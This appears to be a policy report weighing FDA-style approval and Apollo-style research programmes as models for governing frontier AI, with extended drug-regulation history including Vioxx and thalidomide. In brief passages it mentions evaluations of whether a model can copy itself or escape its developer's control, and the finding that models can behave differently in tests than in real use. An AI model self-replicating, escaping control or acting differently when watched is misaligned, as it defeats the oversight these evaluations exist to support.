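# FDA-style approval and Apollo-style research programmes as models for managing AI risk

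## What the two models are and why they are proposed for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. The Apollo programme was the American effort that put the first people on the Moon in 1969. Over the past decade, lawyers, scientists, executives and officials have proposed one or the other as a model for managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want an agency that keeps a potentially dangerous AI system off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe. Others want a government to fund and direct a large research effort, usually to make advanced AI safe and sometimes to build it before a rival does.

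### The FDA and Apollo

A company with a new drug tests it on animals and then on people, in clinical trials that check first for basic toxicity and later for safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then sends the trial results and extensive manufacturing data to the FDA, and it may not market the drug until the agency agrees. In *An FDA for AI?*, Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term approval regulation for any system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not meet this definition, because it required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not give the government power to refuse permission based on them.

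In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, directed the resulting Apollo programme and paid contractors and universities to do most of the work. In its peak year Apollo took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts that share at $100 billion in today's economy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, took a similar share, but it was secret and under military command. Both were mission programmes, research efforts that a government funds and directs towards one stated goal.

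The two models differ mainly in who produces the knowledge. The FDA requires drug developers to produce evidence, then rules on it. In a mission programme, the government funds the work to produce the knowledge and technology. An approval agency therefore depends on tests that already exist, at least in outline, while a mission programme is most useful where they do not. However, a safety research programme would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model, just as NASA could build a rocket but had no power to stop others from launching theirs.

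### Some terms from AI

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. One way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how it behaves and, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, the risks it poses. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which concluded that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights unless they have government help.

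An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might try to get the model to give instructions for making a weapon, or check whether it can copy itself to another computer. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. An evaluation may reveal that a model is badly aligned without showing how to fix it.

Internal use means that a developer's own staff or systems use a model before any public release. Drug regulation has no close counterpart to this. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that never reaches the market mostly sits unused, with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it. An unreleased AI model, by contrast, may already be in use inside the company and can be stolen.

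### The problem each is meant to solve

An approval agency is proposed for AI because firms release new models faster than anyone can show them to be safe. A firm that holds a model back to study it risks losing customers to one that does not. Under an approval rule, a careful firm would no longer lose ground by waiting, because its rivals would have to wait for a decision too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent more than six months testing its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023, but it decided for itself how long to test and what to test for. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, judged the gap between the pace of advance and the available safeguards to be "a critical challenge" in the release for the 2026 edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The release also gives a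 more concrete difficulty, that models can behave differently in tests than in real use.

The case for an Apollo-style programme starts from the argument that firms have reason to spend less on safety research than it is worth to society. A laboratory that develops and publishes a method for making models reliable bears the full expense, while every rival can use the method and the whole public is safer. The argument is weaker when customers pay for the improvement, as they do for a model that follows instructions, because the firm then captures part of the benefit. It applies best to research that makes a model easier to understand but no easier to sell. The economist Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes a "basic market failure" in this sort of work: few researchers have unrestricted access to large models, fewer still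 can pay for the computing, and companies are not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that give up performance to be easier to interpret.

Public money has so far been small by comparison. Britain's Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That is a tenth of Hammond's upper estimate for the cost of training GPT-4. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that leads the project, offers most applicants up to £1 million each. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with no connection to the space programme, argued that funders should aim for roughly $1 billion to $50 billion a year. The width of that range suggests that little is known about how much would be enough or what the money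 would buy.

### From an FDA for algorithms to the Senate

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a private capacity, set out the comparison with drugs in a March 2016 blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms*. His main example was the self-driving car. There was no agreed number of miles its software should log before it was considered fit for the road, and no central body to set one. Tutt chose drugs as the comparison because doctors often know that a drug works without knowing quite how. He expected software that learns from data to be similarly opaque, so that its makers would struggle to predict its outputs or explain them afterwards.

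He proposed an agency with three powers. It would write standards for performance, design and liability. It would work with companies and others on ways to make algorithms transparent. It could also forbid the sale of especially complex algorithms for use in dangerous settings until trials had proved them safe and effective, though most software would not be subject to this power.

Tutt's longer *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), in the *Administrative Law Review*, added an argument from history. Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale in 1938, after a company had dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent and killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. It tightened the rules on trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide. Tutt wanted an agency for algorithms to be set up before a similar disaster. He also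 thought lawsuits and damaged reputations would correct harms too slowly, because people would find it hard to trace an injury to an algorithm and then to a person. Much of this carries over to today's models, but Tutt's proposed test is harder to apply to them. He wanted proof that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and his examples had specific uses, such as steering cars, helping surgeons or balancing power grids, while a frontier model has no single intended use.

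Others took up the idea over the next few years. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wanted set trigger points for review, much as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than food supplements. But the comparison entered national politics only on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when a Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the printed record of that hearing.

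When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, first proposed "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He said somebody had to look at a product before a company put it in front of 100 million people. He also asked for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for public funding of AI safety research. Later in the hearing he said an applicant would have to supply a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside scientists would examine it. Marcus had already suggested in his opening statement an international body for AI safety like CERN, the European physics laboratory, so his testimony included early forms of both models.

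Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as whether it could replicate itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. Marcus's review depended on how many people a product would reach, whereas Altman's licence depended on how capable the system was, so it could apply to development as well as release. Altman said he wanted the licence for the far more powerful systems he expected, not for the models of 2023.

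The third witness disagreed with both. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool could write a joke or help to commit election fraud, which makes it hard to sort tools by use. Her point is a strong argument against relying only on rules about how AI is used. It also raises a problem for the comparison with drugs, because the FDA also approves products for particular uses.

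Critics of technology regulation soon objected. Two of them, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute also quotes, called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The federal government remained interested for a while. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, recommended considering both review before sale and reporting of harm afterwards for high-risk AI, but warned that even a duty to notify the regulator could slow development. Altman then changed his position. When he testified again before the Senate in May 2025, he said that government approval before release would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. In September 2026 he told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that he had expected Congress to set a basic framework after his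 first appearance and that it never had.

Altman had a commercial interest in both versions of his testimony, so neither is a sound basis for judging licensing. Licensing can protect a leading company from smaller competitors, and the absence of licensing can spare it delay. The idea remained under discussion after he stopped supporting it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, spoke of releasing future models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

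### Moonshots and Manhattan Projects

Hammond published his plan for a government project the day before the 2023 hearing. The project would bring the leading companies together to work on safety in secure, state-owned data centres. He preferred this to licensing, which he thought would hamper open research without stopping bad actors. That December, an opinion article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI* called for government laboratories to take a larger role, partly so that public researchers could examine how the big models work.

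The comparison then took on a different purpose. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued against such a project in *The Economist* in March 2025, in an article listed as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (Center for AI Safety, 2025). A month later Chessen and Martell proposed Apollo as a better model for a national AGI effort, arguing that it was civilian and open, with safety research as one of its seven aims.

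So people who invoke Apollo or Manhattan may want different things. Hammond's project would build very powerful models to learn how they fail, while the commission wanted the capability itself. The idea of a mission programme favours neither goal, and a programme that pursued both would have to decide which took priority when they conflicted.

### Four tests

Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions that make drug approval workable under scope, observability and enforceability. They deliberately leave aside whether the benefits of approval outweigh its drawbacks, even for drugs, so this report adds that question as a fourth test. With some adjustment, the four tests also suit an Apollo-style research programme.

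1. Can its object be defined? The FDA rules on an identifiable molecule. An AI regulator would have to say which model, which version of it or which activity needs permission. A mission programme needs a goal, and "make AI safe" is a good deal vaguer than a landing on the Moon.

2. Can the evidence, or progress towards the goal, be measured? Drug regulators know how to look for liver damage and how to estimate its frequency. AI evaluators would need tests that predict harm in real use, and the directors of a research programme would need some way to tell results from mere activity.

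3. Can it be enforced or managed? A regulator cannot stop a model that it does not know exists. For a programme the difficulty is one of organisation: whether many teams can work on parts of the problem at the same time and fit the parts together.

4. What does it cost when it errs? An agency can let a harmful product through, which is wrongful approval, or hold back a good one, which is wrongful delay. A programme can spend billions and learn little. It can also succeed at the wrong thing, and speed up the technology whose dangers it was supposed to reduce.

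## How drug approval makes firms produce evidence

The company that wants a drug approved designs the trials and pays for them. An AI agency modelled on the FDA would need companies to produce evidence in this way as much as it would need the power to refuse approval, because without evidence it could only guess. Drug companies did not always produce such evidence, and it took more than half a century of American legislation to make them do so.

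### The path of a new drug

Before a company may give a new drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND). The application contains animal study results, details of how the drug is made, and a protocol (a written plan) for each trial. A team of FDA specialists, including a doctor, a statistician and a chemist, has 30 days to review it. The team can let the trial go ahead or impose a clinical hold, for example if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research. More often the reviewers suggest improvements, which the company may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards. An ethics panel must also review the plan before anyone takes the drug (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

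Trials on people then run in three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and gather more safety data | About 33% |
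| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find rarer or slower side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. An older count, in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, gives a higher figure for a slightly different step, submission to the FDA. Companies had submitted 2,789 of the 16,723 drugs in clinical development with reliable records, or about one in six. They had neither submitted nor abandoned some of the others. On either count, companies never submit most of their drugs to the FDA for a final ruling.

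A company that still believes in its drug after phase III submits a dossier with its evidence and proposed label. For a long time the FDA generally wanted two large controlled trials, which compare patients on the drug with similar patients not taking it. *Step 3* still gives two as the requirement, but since 1997 the law has also allowed the agency to accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence, which might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts or from its use in a related disease.

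The agency has recently moved towards making one trial the norm. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in February 2026, when Makary was FDA commissioner, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary resigned in May (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), and the acting commissioner who replaced him retreated from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, is therefore a better guide to current policy. It explains how a company can rely on one trial. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft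 as making one trial the default. In general, either that trial must be "highly persuasive" or the confirmatory evidence must be "strong".

Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that fund extra FDA reviewers, and in return the agency commits to target times for reviewing dossiers. By 2002 the target was to review new drugs within ten months, Meadows reports. The reviewers also check the proposed label, which draws on the trials to describe the drug's uses and possible harms for doctors and patients.

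The FDA keeps collecting evidence once a drug is on sale, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people. Companies must report harmful events, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The agency can inspect factories, ask for further trials, add warnings to the label, restrict the drug's use or, in rare cases, take it off the market.

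Companies have been much slower to produce evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of those drugs, and five years later they had completed 26. This is probably because a company already selling its drug has much less to gain from finishing another study. If so, the right to demand tests is much less useful when no decision depends on them.

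### How the law came to require proof

At the start of the twentieth century, no federal law protected Americans from useless or dangerous drugs such as William Radam's Microbe Killer. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated medicines and false labels. This suited the science of the time, because government chemists could analyse a drug's contents much more easily than anyone could show whether it worked. But companies did not have to submit anything before they sold a drug, and the government had to prove that a label was false before it could remove the product.

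The government found it very difficult to stop the sale of worthless medicines. In 1910 it seized a large quantity of a worthless cancer remedy, but the Supreme Court held that the Pure Food and Drug Act did not cover false claims about effectiveness. Congress then banned false claims made with intent to defraud, so prosecutors had to show what the seller knew. Meadows describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury still found in his favour.

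A bill to overhaul the law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. Congress acted only after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, had killed 107 people. From 1938 a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the company. The FDA's new veto was still weak, because an application was approved automatically if the agency did not act on it within a set time.

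The third step came in 1962, when Congress required companies to prove, using well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred drugs from sale until the FDA had approved them. Congress was mostly responding to Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and on the poor evidence behind many drugs. Pharmacologists had explained to Kefauver how a well-controlled study differed from the usual kind. The law is often attributed to thalidomide, but that disaster happened mainly in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the US market under the existing law, and news of her work created public support for the change. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of 4,000 older drugs that had reached the market on proof of safety alone.

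Disasters explain the timing of Congress's drug laws better than their content. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials, and that its idea of testing in phases owed much to cancer researchers. If Congress had required controlled trials in 1906, few people would have known how to run them.

### Why companies test more than they would choose to

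In theory, if a regulator wants more proof than a company would want for its own purposes, the company has to do more testing to get its product approved. Two formal models make this more precise, and the second also shows when it stops being true.

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, developed the first model with political scientist Michael Ting. In their 2007 paper, a company has a product of uncertain quality and knows slightly more about it than the regulator does. At each stage, the company can pay for an experiment whose result everyone sees, apply for approval, or give up. If the product is approved, the company's reward equals the product's quality, and the regulator's reward equals that quality minus a fixed amount, *k*, which can stand for the public's fear of a safety disaster.

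In Carpenter and Ting's model, *k* is high enough that no product is acceptable without some testing. A product with good early prospects needs one successful experiment, and one with weaker prospects needs two. If the regulator's standard were lower than the company's, the regulator would have no reason to require tests. The regulator also learns from when companies apply, since those with the best prospects tend to apply early, while those with weaker results test again or withdraw. The threat of refusal keeps the worst products from reaching the regulator, but it is less effective at screening out products that fall just short of the standard.

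In *Research and the Approval Process*, the economists Henry and Ottaviani (2019) assume, more cynically, that the company earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it pays for research only to persuade the regulator. As results come in, both sides revise their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company applies if the estimate rises to an upper threshold and abandons the product if it falls to a lower one.

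How sure a regulator should be that a product is good before approving it depends on the benefit of approving a good product, *G*, and the loss from approving a bad one, *L*. Approval is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the product is good is at least *L* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *G*, the minimum is 19/20, or 95 percent.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which roughly match the stages of American law. In the early system, a company presented its evidence, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. The company stops testing as soon as it has the minimum evidence needed to persuade them. The 1938 act let the FDA ask for more. A regulator that does not pay for the research will demand more than the minimum, so companies with promising drugs test for longer, but those with disappointing early results give up sooner because they need more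 evidence to win approval. After 1962 the FDA could in effect commit itself to a standard in advance. The best standard to commit to is lower than the one a regulator would insist on case by case, because a lower standard keeps more companies testing.

So approval regulation produces more evidence about products that look promising and can produce less about the rest. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that commits to a standard would make no mistakes if research were free and instant. But when research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, letting the company decide when to stop testing can be better for society than strict regulation. Theory alone cannot establish how expensive research is, or how harmful delay is, for drugs.

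Each model covers a single product, whereas a real drug company applies to the FDA repeatedly. It usually has several drugs in development and, partly because of patents, earns more from new drugs than from old ones. Even a very profitable company therefore depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives it a strong reason to behave well, since a good reputation with the regulator can make approval more likely and faster. The incentive would be weaker for a company that had only one product or did not expect to survive until its next application.

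### An invented example

Suppose a company has a new product with a 50 percent chance of being safe. A test passes 90 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones. To see how likely a product that passes is to be safe, imagine 1,000 such products, of which 500 are safe.

After one test, 450 safe products and 50 unsafe ones have passed, so a product that passes has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If those 500 products then take a second, independent test, 405 safe products and 5 unsafe ones pass, which raises the chance to about 98.8 percent. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by nine, from 1 to 1 before testing to 9 to 1 after the first test and 81 to 1 after the second.

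A company willing to sell a product with a 50 percent chance of being safe runs no tests. If a regulator requires a 95 percent chance, the company must run two, because passing one raises the chance to only 90 percent. Out of 1,000 products, the number of unsafe ones that reach the public falls from 500 to 5, but the requirement also keeps out 95 safe ones that fail a test.

The company will pay for two tests only if approval is worth enough. Suppose approval is worth $100 million, each test costs $20 million, and the company drops any product that fails. It has a 41 percent chance of passing both tests, which is worth $41 million on average. It always pays for the first test and pays for the second half the time, so it expects to spend $30 million and goes ahead. If each test costs $30 million, the expected cost rises to $45 million and the company runs no tests. It would have run one test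 at that price if the regulator had accepted a 90 percent chance, since half of all products pass. The example illustrates Henry and Ottaviani's warning that requiring two tests instead of one can lead a company to run none.

Similar arithmetic applies to real drug trials. Prasad and Makary calculate that a substance with no effect would pass one trial by chance 250 times in 10,000, but would pass two only about 6 times. They estimate that a single pivotal trial, the kind that approval depends on, costs between $30 million and $150 million. They also point out that extra trials do not fix a poor design. If each trial compares the new drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use, all of them may mislead in the same way. The second test in the invented example was so valuable only because its errors were independent of the first test's errors.

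There is some sign that companies produce about as much evidence as the FDA asks for. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) looked at new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, while the agency was becoming more flexible. The number of studies behind each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the mix of drugs may also have changed. For instance, single trials already supported most cancer drug approvals, so a rise in the share of cancer drugs could also have lowered the number of studies per approval.

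### What the system depends on

Drug approval works only if the regulator knows what it is ruling on and who made it, which is the first condition on Carpenter and Ezell's list. The law helps define the molecule through categories such as the "new molecular entity". Since everyone in a trial takes the same substance, the FDA can also pool data from thousands of patients. The companies are easy to find because drug development is expensive and they must claim patents to protect their molecules. Each application also has a sponsor, the firm that prepares and submits the dossier, whether or not it discovered the drug.

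The risks must be measurable too. Toxicologists know where to look first for harm, even though a drug could in principle do almost anything to the body. One branch of cancer medicine, for instance, studies the damage that cancer drugs do to the heart. Doctors can define and recognise these harms, which are usually common enough in large trials for statisticians to estimate how often they occur.

Both models of approval assume that the regulator can see the tests, which is nearly true in practice. A company needs an IND to run a trial in the United States, and the trial takes place in clinics and hospitals that also answer to other authorities. Outside scientists and statisticians routinely help design and analyse it. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell note that many important trials go unreported.

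It is also hard to develop and sell a drug in secret, and the FDA has much help in preventing this. Insurers generally pay only if the patient has a recognised doctor and the drug is on their list. Doctors control prescriptions, and injured patients can sue. Some activity escapes, such as the sale of food supplements or the use of home-grown cannabis as medicine, but it is at the edges of the market. The number of companies is also manageable, especially for any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, but say this is unproven.

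Regulation partly created several of these conditions. The definitions came from the law, and the IND made trials visible. Regulated companies also set up departments to deal with the regulator, and those departments produce much of the information it uses. An industry that does not meet the conditions today might meet more of them after a few years of regulation, though I would not expect this to work equally well for every condition.

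A legislature can set up a trial register fairly quickly, but researchers have spent a century or more learning how drugs harm the body.

### Carpenter and Ezell's verdict on AI

Frontier models did badly against this list in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell thought that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet. The main obstacles they saw were the difficulty of enforcing both rigorous testing and limits on developing and releasing models, and, perhaps more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. AI evaluators mostly lack the large samples and well-defined harms that drug regulators work with.

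They wrote that nothing in their comparison should be "construed as an impossibility result" and that it would be premature to treat the obstacles to approval as permanent, but they did not argue that AI must end up with an approval system. They advised learning first from lighter rules, such as duties to register models and report incidents, while testing methods improve.

The history of drug law gives this advice some support. The federal government spent three decades removing bad drugs after sale before it gained a general power to stop them beforehand. European regulators were once less strict than the FDA, but over time they moved towards the American approach rather than lowering standards elsewhere.

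Carpenter and Ezell also raise the most serious objection to developing AI regulation gradually, that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. American drug law improved after terrible but limited disasters. After Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress was able to change the law before the next such medicine appeared. Regulating AI in the same gradual way assumes that early AI disasters will be similarly limited.

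## What drug approval costs when it errs

Unless the evidence improves, a drug regulator that adopts a stricter standard approves fewer harmful drugs but causes more delay for good ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported that the FDA was under attack for both kinds of error. Critics of the industry said company money had kept unsafe medicines on the market, while patient groups and investors complained that bureaucracy was slowing innovation.

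### Why the blame is unequal

When a drug injures people, they can find out what they took, sue the company and testify before Congress. People who die while a good drug is under review usually don't learn that it might have saved them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay by opponents of AI licensing, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious because nobody blames the agency for them.

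Henry and Ottaviani's approval threshold shows how much unequal blame could raise the standard for approval. Suppose a bad drug does as much harm as a good drug does good. Approval is then worthwhile on average once the drug is more likely than not to be good. But if officials expect nine times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for an equally harmful delay, they will wait until the drug has a 90 percent chance of being good.

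People sometimes blame the FDA for delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside its headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments. These patients knew what they were waiting for and had organised. According to a former FDA employee writing in the magazine Asterisk, the agency then let patients with no alternative take experimental drugs, and began to accept fewer trials and faster measures of success. Economists had complained for years that new drugs reached Europe first, but their complaints had much less effect.

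### Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. More than 80 million people worldwide took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*.

The first widely known sign of trouble was VIGOR, a Merck trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach damage compared with naproxen, an older painkiller. But about 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent on naproxen, or about 20 people against 4 if the groups were equal in size. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it. The FDA received the results in June 2000, and the drug's label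 carried a warning from April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, thought the warning was useless because doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before. He and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente searched the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx (KFF Health News, *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*). Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on the low dose had 1.5 times the risk. Graham told the Senate that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). A few weeks after he reported his findings, a Merck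 trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and Merck withdrew the drug.

Nobody knows exactly how many people Vioxx killed. Graham's study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Using the risks seen in Merck's trials instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases, of which 30 to 40 percent were probably fatal, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* accepts a figure of about 100,000 heart attacks but puts the deaths at about 10,000. Another circulating figure, 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide, comes from multiplying 80 million users by the extra risk in the placebo trial. It is almost certainly too high, because that risk appeared after about 18 months and many people take painkillers for much less time.

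The FDA's worst failure with Vioxx was probably its slowness to correct its decision to approve the drug. It is harder to say that the approval itself, in 1999, was wrong. Graham told the Senate that an earlier Merck study had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks, but he did not say how many heart attacks that involved. The case for acting was much stronger by the summer of 2000.

Graham offered two explanations for this. The office that had approved the drug also decided what to do about later evidence against it, so acting meant admitting a mistake. The office also wanted 95 percent certainty that a drug was harmful before treating it as unsafe. Requiring that much certainty that a drug works protects patients, but requiring it as proof of harm leaves them exposed to a drug that may be killing people. Graham was a party to the dispute, and the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported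 that his superior rejected his warnings about several other drugs. Merck's control of the evidence made matters worse. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the company designed, paid for and ran another Vioxx trial whose published report left out some of the deaths.

The affair also damaged public confidence in the FDA. The share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006.

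### Thalidomide and beta blockers

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a refusal that proved right. Graham told the Senate that the drug had caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children born overseas between 1957 and 1961. At the FDA, Frances Kelsey held up the drug by repeatedly asking the company for better safety data, partly because of reports of nerve damage. She had not foreseen the birth defects, but she was still asking for data when doctors abroad linked them to the drug. The delay also did little harm, because doctors had other sedatives to prescribe.

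The FDA's delay gave it time to learn of the drug's danger, but the decisive evidence came from families in countries that had already allowed the drug. If every country had held it back without further tests, nobody would have discovered the danger.

Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, are the standard example of wrongful delay. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) until 1978. The essay cites unnamed experts who estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

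A toll of that size is plausible. In the US government-sponsored Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack took either propranolol or a placebo. Over about two years, 7.2 percent of the propranolol group died, compared with 9.8 percent of the placebo group, a difference of 26 deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, giving the drug to 200,000 more survivors a year would have prevented about 5,200 deaths in each year's group.

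The trial ended only in 1981, however, so the FDA did not have this proof in the 1970s. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses once it was on the market for any use, so some patients who might have benefited could still get it. The FDA's caution also protected Americans from another beta blocker, practolol, which the agency never approved. British doctors began to prescribe practolol in 1970, and within a few years it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. The delay in approving beta blockers probably caused many deaths, but the number depends on how many more doctors would have prescribed them, and for what, if the FDA had moved faster.

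### What the studies of delay measured

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law, which required companies to prove that drugs worked. He built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies had introduced before the law, based largely on the size of the market, and used it to predict that they would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. They actually introduced about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost much more from the missing drugs than they had gained from the removal of useless ones.

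The drop was real, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law caused all of it. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, though by less. This suggests that regulation caused part of the American decline and something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a cure. Daniel Carpenter said on Conversations with Tyler (2021) that Peltzman's article was mostly about the regulation of research, so it is weak evidence that FDA reviewers were slow.

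Later studies looked at review speed, which rose after companies began paying user fees in 1992. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved more years of life than were lost to unsafe drugs. This held even when they blamed the fees for all the harm from drugs of that period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Their estimate left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

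In the same year, Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Carpenter's team blamed the rush, and the FDA disputed this. The comparison has a weakness, because reviewers may leave their hardest decisions until last, and difficult drugs could cause more problems however long the review took. The former employee in Asterisk says that the FDA no longer lags behind Europe and has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world.

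Estimates of development cost are even less direct. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) used confidential company data on 106 drugs and put the average cost per approved drug at $2.6 billion. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public records for 63 drugs and estimated $1.3 billion. Both figures include spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Neither isolates the cost of regulation, because an unregulated company would still have to find a promising drug and would probably run some trials.

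### Approval on stand-in measures

Regulators can reduce delay by accepting a measure that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. For example, a cancer trial might record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The FDA has had an accelerated approval programme for drugs tested this way since 1992, with further trials to follow.

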